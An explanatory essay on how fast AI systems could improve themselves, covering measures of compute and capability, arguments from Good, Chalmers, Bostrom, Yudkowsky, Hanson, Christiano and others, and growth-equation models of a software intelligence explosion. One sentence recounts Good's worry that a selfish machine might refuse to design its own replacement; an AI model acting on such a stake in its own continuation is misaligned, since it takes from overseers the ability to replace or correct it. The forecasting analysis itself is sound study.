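# How fast AI could improve itself, and what limits the rate

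## What recursive self-improvement is and how its speed is measured

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help with the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The phrase probably comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was using it by 2001. The subject was speculative for decades, but AI companies now hand much of their own programming to their models, and economists, forecasters and the companies themselves are trying to estimate how fast the process could run.

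Writers disagree about how much the term "recursive self-improvement" covers. Some reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human help. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves the size of the effect to be settled by evidence.

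### The loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part of AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments or generating data. That research produces a better system. The company that built it then uses it for the next round of research, where it does more of the work or does it better, and the cycle repeats.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the cycle in terms of a workforce: better AI enlarges the effective research staff, which then builds better AI. They estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (text fragments about the size of a short word) a day. Models produced some 500,000 tokens each on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing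 for a tenfold uncertainty either way, while leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that a system with an expert's ability would cost about as much to run as present models do. If it cost a hundred times more, the same chips would supply a hundredth as many researchers.

AI can help to improve AI in several ways, at very different speeds. It can help to design chips, make the next model's training cheaper, fine-tune an existing model, or rewrite the scaffold, which is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Ord estimates that one round of improvement takes seconds for a scaffold, months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Most of the recent literature concentrates on software because a company can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips need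 factories.

### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

Compute is computing power, and AI research uses it in three ways. Training compute is used for the run that produces a finished model. Experiment compute is used for trial runs, from which researchers learn what works. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including the ones that do research inside the company. All three draw on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90. Inference now increasingly competes for these chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its internal coding models' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

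Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. When A doubles, the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The compute needed to train a model that predicts text as accurately fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about every nine months. Estimates that cover the whole process of building a model are higher, at up to tenfold a year. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives "effective compute", so doubling training efficiency is worth roughly as much as doubling the chips.

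An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. In symbols, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂ log Y / ∂ log X. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5, then 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more discoveries, and doubling the number of researchers produces roughly 41 per cent more.

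Elasticities multiply along a chain, so they are useful for describing loops. Suppose 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency adds 0.8 per cent to research effort, and 1 per cent more effort adds 0.5 per cent to the rate of discovery. The whole chain then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues build their model from such chains. In its basic form, progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of all the chains from efficiency back to the discovery of further efficiency add up to more than one.

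### Help, full automation, acceleration and explosion

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often confuse four conditions. The weakest is that AI helps with research. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task in that research at least as well and as cheaply as human researchers. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in compute, human researchers or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion is AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A software intelligence explosion does this through better algorithms, data and training methods on a roughly fixed stock of chips. This usage follows Chan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" more strictly, as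 capabilities reaching infinity in finite time, so the same future could count as an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second.

None of these conditions guarantees the next. If a laboratory's researchers spend half their time writing code and AI takes over all of it, their output at most doubles, because choosing experiments and interpreting results still take as long as before. Full automation of the research may still be far away, even though AI is already helping a great deal.

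Suppose AI can now do the other half of the job too. The laboratory replaces its staff with a much larger number of AI researchers, who double algorithmic efficiency in a month. The same chips can then run twice as many of them. But if ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, twice as many researchers have three times as much work to do. Each doubling therefore takes one and a half times as long as the last, and the next three take 1.5 months, 2.25 months and nearly 3.4 months. Progress speeds up abruptly when research is fully automated, then slows with each doubling.

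If each doubling takes only 1.9 times as much research as the last, twice the staff finishes it in 95 per cent of the time, and the acceleration sustains itself but can still be gentle. Starting from a doubling that takes four months, the first ten doublings take about 32 months, and by the end doublings come only about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. If the laboratory has by then found most of the available efficiency gains, no explosion follows. Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must end the acceleration at some point, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

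The four conditions also don't have to occur in order. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration can sustain itself with a fixed human staff if better AI speeds up research enough.

### Three meanings of "fast"

A forecast of fast AI progress may refer to any of three measures. The first is the growth rate, which rises if algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now grows ninefold. The second is how many years of past progress fit into one year. In the same example that number is two, not three, because two triplings make a ninefold increase. The third is the calendar time it takes to get from AI that matches human experts to AI far beyond them.

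Ord considers a case in which AI simply runs the course of human-only research ten times faster. Each year would bring a decade of progress, but progress would follow the same curve as before, with no further acceleration after the initial jump. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, so this one-off jump would not qualify. Regulators and safety teams would still find it hard to keep up.

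The time it takes to reach a given capability depends on when progress speeds up as well as on how fast it eventually gets. Suppose a gap in capability would take ten years to cross at the old pace. A laboratory that jumps straight to ten times that pace crosses it in one year. A second laboratory that starts at the old pace and doubles it every year makes seven years' worth of progress in its first three years and crosses the whole gap in about 3.4 years. It takes longer than the first laboratory even though its progress keeps accelerating and reaches sixteen times the old pace in the fifth year.

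The size of a speed-up also depends on what is measured, so a company could describe the same year as a twofold speed-up in overall capability, a threefold speed-up in algorithms or a ninefold speed-up in researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the pace of overall capability progress. Capability comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms come in turn from researchers' labour and experiment compute. If these matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic figure. Cotra widens that figure to between two and three, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times.

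### Measuring capability

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of capability and tracking how the compute needed to reach it falls. Capability itself has no natural unit, so some researchers use a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores are abstract, so it also provides curves that convert a score into the expected result on each benchmark.

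The METR time horizon, named after the organisation that devised it, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes. Chan and colleagues report that horizons at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised figures, puts the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The tasks are mostly coding, an area AI companies have focused on. Long tasks are also expensive to build. When the record horizon was 12 hours, the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warned that models would soon exceed what the test could measure.

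A time horizon could even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake in 5 per cent of the hours of human-equivalent work it does. Its horizon is then about 13.5 hours. At 1 per cent the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1 per cent it is 693. Raising hourly reliability from 95 to 99.9 per cent therefore lengthens the horizon about fiftyfold, and a model that made no fatal mistakes would have an infinite horizon. As Ord points out, such a model would perfectly complete the kinds of task in the benchmark, at any length. It might still be poor at learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity, if the tasks never require these abilities. Another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

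The choice of scale also changes the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord doubts that either description is the correct one.

The ECI raises the same difficulty, because linear growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. At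 that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to effective compute growing more than eightfold a year.

Whether AI progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI looked for acceleration since 2023 in four metrics and found strong evidence of it in three: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It found none in the fourth. Whether progress reaches infinity at a finite date depends less on the choice of measure, because if a measure does so, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Ord cautions that this does not hold between measures of different kinds, such as when a time horizon goes to infinity while reliability reaches only 100 per cent.

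### The position in late 2026

AI now does much of the work of AI research, and at least one leading company's progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. AI research is therefore not fully automated, and its acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.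 They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think overstates it. But the survey is from April 2026, and Chan and colleagues expect that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

An estimate of how fast the process could go from here has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which premises do the arguments for a fast or a slow explosion depend on?
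2. Which equation links the present level of AI to its rate of progress, and what does that equation imply?
3. Does a growing AI workforce outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas?
4. Would a shortage of compute, data or human judgement hold the research back?
5. How long must one round of improvement take, and how far can it shrink?
6. Do AI systems become harder to improve as they grow more complex?
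7. Could computer models of human brains offer another route, and how fast could such minds improve themselves?
8. How much does AI already speed up AI research, and what forecast follows from all the answers together?

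## The arguments for a fast and a slow explosion, and the premise each depends on

People argued about the speed of an intelligence explosion for decades before any AI had a measurable effect on research. Their conclusions differed widely, mostly because they assumed different things about how much each improvement adds to the next and how long the next one takes.

### From better designers to better designs

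Good (1962) published an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. Good therefore guessed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine to match a baby would cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton only a little more than that. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science, meaning "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and guessed that it would come in 1978.

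Later writers usually quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

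Step 3 follows from the definition, but step 4 needs more support. The philosopher David Chalmers gave some in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans designed the machine, and it can design something better than anything humans can design, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But this does not show how much better each machine is than the last, or how long it takes to build. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. In their models, an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short.

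Chalmers restated the argument using three levels of intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++, within centuries.

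Each step holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. War or a decision by people or machines not to continue could stop them. Chalmers thought such decisions were the most likely obstacle. Good had already worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

Chalmers's deadlines are loose enough to allow an explosion that lasts for decades. His case for the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence rises by only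 about 21 per cent in total, however many generations there are.

The thesis also doesn't specify a timescale. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at one a week, but nearly 25 years at two a year. Chalmers bases his argument for a fast explosion on a separate premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already worked out in 1985 what would follow if the designers kept getting faster.

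Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He notes that Alan Turing and an average person differ relatively little in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Small differences in ability can evidently have large effects. But Turing did not design a mind more intelligent than his own, and one example cannot show that the effects stay large over dozens of rounds. Chalmers makes the thesis easier to defend by requiring it to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

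The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument defines each step as having at least a fixed minimum size. That answers the formal objection, but the argument then assumes that a step of that size is always possible, which McDermott doubted. Chalmers agreed that proportionality was the key issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

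A teacher in one audience gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests two reasons this may fail. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may limit what any pupil can learn. AI designers can avoid the second problem, at least for a while, by changing the architecture or adding hardware. The proportionality thesis concerns whether they can also avoid the first.

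Chalmers argues that the case for an explosion holds even if, as some critics claim, there is no single quantity called intelligence. It needs only some ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply with much less effect elsewhere.

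### Whether the returns shrink

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the problem into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each unit of improvement takes. If a project applies 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 10 units, the system gains 10 points a year. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance raises the gain to 20 points a year. If effort and recalcitrance both double, the gain stays at 10.

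The system could instead supply the effort itself, at one unit a year for each point of intelligence, starting from 100 points. If recalcitrance stays at 10, the system grows exponentially, at 10 per cent a year. If recalcitrance rises from 10 in proportion to intelligence, the system gains 10 points every year, so its percentage growth falls. Percentage growth can rise only if recalcitrance falls or effort grows faster than intelligence.

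Bostrom thought that effort would surge once the system did most of the work of improving itself, perhaps while recalcitrance was still low. The formula alone does not support this, because it is consistent with a fast explosion, a slow one or none. The speed depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves, which has to be determined by other means.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats an AI's thinking as an investment. The AI uses it to obtain better algorithms or more hardware, which give it more thinking to invest. He labels the return k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor leads to. If k is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady, as in the world economy. An explosion requires k well above 1 and quick reinvestment.

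Self-improvement could stall if performance rises only with the natural logarithm of effort. In that case, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.91 units of performance. Reinvesting that gain as extra work raises the total to only about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, illustrates why quick reinvestment also matters. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration and draws no conclusion about AI from it, but he expects an AI to prefer improvements that pay off quickly, such as changes to its own code, over building chip factories. An investment that returns 0.1 per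 cent an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the returns are reinvested every hour.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. On the dates he uses, *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, preceded *Homo erectus* by about 3.2 million years, and *Homo sapiens* followed 1.8 million years later. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the later step should have taken far longer. Brain size is also evidence against shrinking returns. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have evolved to be smaller and use less energy as they became more efficient, but they grew.

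Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection probably favoured intelligence more and more strongly, but argues from the mathematics of evolution that this could not have hidden much of the rising difficulty of improving intelligence. A mutation that gives its carriers an advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent probability of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent probability and takes about 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each further improvement had dwindled, the evolution of intelligence would therefore have nearly stopped.

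Yudkowsky argues from the evolution of brains that AI's self-improvement would accelerate. Evolution improved brains under roughly steady pressure and produced steady or slightly accelerating gains. *Homo erectus* did not redesign its own brain, but an AI could use each gain in ability to find the next one, so the pressure for improvement would rise.

This is good evidence against the claim that greater intelligence always takes exponentially more hardware or effort, but it is less clear how far it applies to AI research. Humans may owe much of their success to language, which lets knowledge accumulate across people and generations, and a species can cross the threshold of acquiring language only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed this threshold, since they cannot copy skills from one brain to another as AIs could. But he does not show that going further would bring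 gains as large as crossing it did.

Different steps may also be hard for evolution and for engineers. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should generally find the steps easier because they can plan. Evolution, by contrast, has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because the wheel lacks useful intermediate forms. If the early steps were much easier for engineers than for evolution but the last ones only slightly easier, AI progress would slow as it approached human level. Yudkowsky considers this possible but improbable. He also cannot derive a timetable from his evidence, and thinks the period from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could last years, months, days or seconds.

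### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson argued that a runaway project was unlikely in 2008 blog posts, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company, UberTool, that develops tools that improve one another, keeps the results to itself and emerges able to dominate most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding.

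Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI is the same, no single project can supply more than a small share of the improvements it needs, so each project will advance along with the others. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also finds that academic progress, measured by citations, does not come in large lumps in any field.

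Yudkowsky thought AIs differed from human teams with good tools in how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but did not change their brains. Hanson did not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that the disagreement depends partly on whether improvements spread from one project to another. Poor countries can catch up with rich ones because technology crosses borders, but chimpanzees could not catch up with humans because human genes did not spread to them. AI projects should stay close together if they can easily copy or buy one another's advances. One project could pull away if they keep their advances secret or build systems too different to share parts. Very high returns would also favour a single winner. If one discovery led to superintelligence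 within five seconds, the nearest rival would be unlikely to make the same discovery in that time.

Hanson's argument is more about who would advance than about how fast. As Yudkowsky reports it, Hanson expected the world economy to double every 1 to 12 months once machines could do human work, with computer emulations of human brains as his leading example. That is slow only compared with an explosion lasting days. The argument looks weaker if the estimate by Chan and colleagues is roughly right, because a company with millions of AI researchers could produce thousands of small insights by itself. It would still lack a large community of outside users, but that matters less for research it can test on its own chips.

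### A smooth approach or a jump

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output had been growing by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 or 24 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth in world output on record. It would also bring large changes sooner than a fast takeoff, because weaker AI would already be transforming the economy before the strongest AI arrived.

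His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be very useful, so people will invest heavily in it and use it widely.
3. So progress and the economy will speed up before the extremely capable AI arrives.

The argument fails if a small improvement in design can produce a huge improvement in usefulness. Human evolution looks like an example. Humans are closely related to chimpanzees and have very similar brains, but only humans build rockets. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so many easy improvements remained when that ability began to matter. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should leave fewer easy improvements unmade.

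Yudkowsky expected something closer to a jump. In his 2013 paper, he argued that a self-improving AI without outside help either gets stuck or breaks through into rapid growth, and that the range between the two need not be wide. So far the evidence favours Christiano's view that the approach would be gradual. AI has sped up research at Anthropic even though the feedback loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop has been getting stronger. But this evidence doesn't show what happens after the loop becomes self-sustaining, and a gradual approach could still end in very fast growth.

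Christiano's test also measures the economy, which may respond to AI research only after a delay. Suppose an AI company makes several years of software progress in a few months while most businesses carry on as before. If the resulting systems then double world output within a year, no four-year doubling will have come first, so the takeoff counts as fast on Christiano's test even if AI capabilities never jumped.

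### Why earlier feedback loops have not exploded

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular environment, and that most of what people can do comes from the tools and culture around them, so improving a single brain would achieve little. He also argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries give scientists better instruments, computers and methods. Yet by his account, scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the effort put into it has grown exponentially. He expected self-improving AI to run into the same obstacles.

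Yudkowsky replied the same year that chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to do what people do, so the brain must matter as well as the environment. In his 2013 paper, he had also argued against the claim that intelligence is tied to its surroundings, on the grounds that brains that evolved to make bows and arrows can also program computers.

That paper also bears on Chollet's comparison with science. Farming, science and computers have all made people more productive, but nobody has been able to use the gains to enlarge human brains, speed up neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent, but that does not remove the problem Chollet describes. If exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress, AI research may need a workforce that grows very quickly just to keep its pace. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure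 it, as it does with chess ratings.

The philosopher David Thorstad gathers several of these doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will go through a period of accelerated growth, causing a break in human history. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest, and that growth must eventually meet physical and resource limits. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, and that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence.

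These objections are strong reasons to doubt any confident prediction that growth will keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. They are weaker against a shorter explosion. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows progress only if it outpaces the growth of the AI workforce. A chain of research tasks with one slow step can still speed up a great deal before that step takes up most of the time.

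Physical limits matter only if they are close. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. In 1962, Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, although he mentioned that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can be explosive over a very large range of capability and still eventually level off.

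Chalmers also argues that even if diminishing returns or a ceiling on intelligence limited how clever AI could become, it could still become much faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in the five years of the Manhattan Project. Work at that speed could have much the same effect as an intelligence explosion, provided it does not have to wait for slow experiments.

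### From premises to measurements

Most of these disagreements come down to four quantities that researchers can measure or at least put limits on.

| Quantity | Favours a fast explosion | Favours a slow one or none | Whose argument depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort | The AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find | Ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows | Chalmers, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Chollet, Thorstad |
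| Bottlenecks | AI can supply or replace whatever is scarce | Research has to wait for experiments, data or outside users | Hanson, Thorstad |
| Time per round | Each round is short, or keeps getting shorter | Training or testing sets a long minimum | Chalmers, Yudkowsky |
| Ceilings | The limits are far above present AI | The limits are close | Good, Chalmers, Thorstad |

Christiano's argument depends on how these quantities change over time, particularly whether AI's contribution to research rises gradually or all at once.

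Chalmers's example, in which each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, can show how much each quantity matters. Suppose a generation takes ten weeks, nine for research and one for a training run. A hundredfold improvement then takes 49 generations, or about nine and a half years. If faster AI cuts the research time almost to nothing but cannot shorten the training run, those 49 generations take a little under a year. If a shortage of experiments limits each gain to 5 per cent, a hundredfold improvement takes 95 generations. A ceiling at ten times the starting level ends the process within 25 generations. If each gain is half the one before, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent, however short the generations become.

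## Choose a growth equation and work out what it implies

Most estimates of how fast AI could improve itself start from an equation developed to explain economic growth. It relates the pace of discovery to the number of researchers and how much they have already discovered. Applied to AI, it gives a condition for progress to keep accelerating on its own and a rough timetable.

### The equation for human researchers

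In earlier growth models, a larger research workforce made growth permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, among other things. Cunningham and colleagues apply his model to AI. With A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour, and leaving out constants, the usual form is:

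dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the amount by which efficiency rises per unit of time. The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers, so it measures what extra researchers add. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises the rate of discovery by only about 52 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

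growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the staff stays the same size, the growth rate of efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles. If β were 0, the same staff could keep up the same percentage growth forever, but studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that steady growth takes more and more research.

Growth stays steady only if efficiency grows r times as fast as the staff, where r = λ/β. If r is 1.4 and the staff grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency grows by about 14 per cent a year. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) describes r as the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. The two definitions agree when growth is steady.

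Forethought gives some reasons to expect a relationship of this form. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by a percentage, not a fixed amount. Manufacturing has followed a similar pattern. Over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But this evidence is indirect, and Forethought thinks the form of the equation is one of the likelier sources of a serious mistake in its analysis.

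### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to K × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt ∝ (K × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again:

growth rate of A ∝ K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency now supplies more researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also leaves only harder ideas to find, which lowers the growth rate through β. Progress accelerates by itself if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Adding up the strengths of the feedback chains, as Cunningham and colleagues do, gives the same condition. The direct chain from efficiency to further discovery has strength 1 − β and the chain through AI labour has strength λ, so their sum exceeds 1 when λ > β.

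If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, so progress slows, though it can still be fast for a while. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. An r of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence, but Forethought suggests people might keep progress close to exponential by imposing restrictions when it seemed too fast and lifting them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did during the Covid pandemic.

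If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the last. The laboratory described earlier, where each doubling took three times as much research as the last, therefore had an r of about 0.63. The laboratory where each doubling took 1.9 times as much had an r of about 1.08.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use this equation to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, so r is about 1.39. They use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. They leave out any shortage of compute or data.

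The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth only about two weeks. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

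4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. If the series continued forever, it would total only 19 months, so the equation reaches infinity at a finite date (singular growth).

The result is sensitive to λ − β. If the difference is zero, the nine doublings take about 40 months and progress never speeds up. If it is −0.3, they take about 107 months, and the ninth alone takes almost two years. Yet β is the same in all three cases, and λ falls only from 1.40 to 1.01 to 0.71.

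### Why r does not settle the speed

Two forecasts can use the same r and still give different speeds, because r determines whether progress accelerates, but how strongly it accelerates also depends on β. The growth rate depends on λ − β, which equals β × (r − 1). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.43, r is still about 1.39, but each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last instead of 76 per cent. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times as fast.

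| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 21 months | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 27 months | 37 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 40 months | Never |
| 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 123% | 107 months | Never |

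For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to rise about 370-fold if λ is 1.40 and about a millionfold if λ is 0.6. A physical limit is therefore much more likely to stop the slower acceleration before progress becomes that fast.

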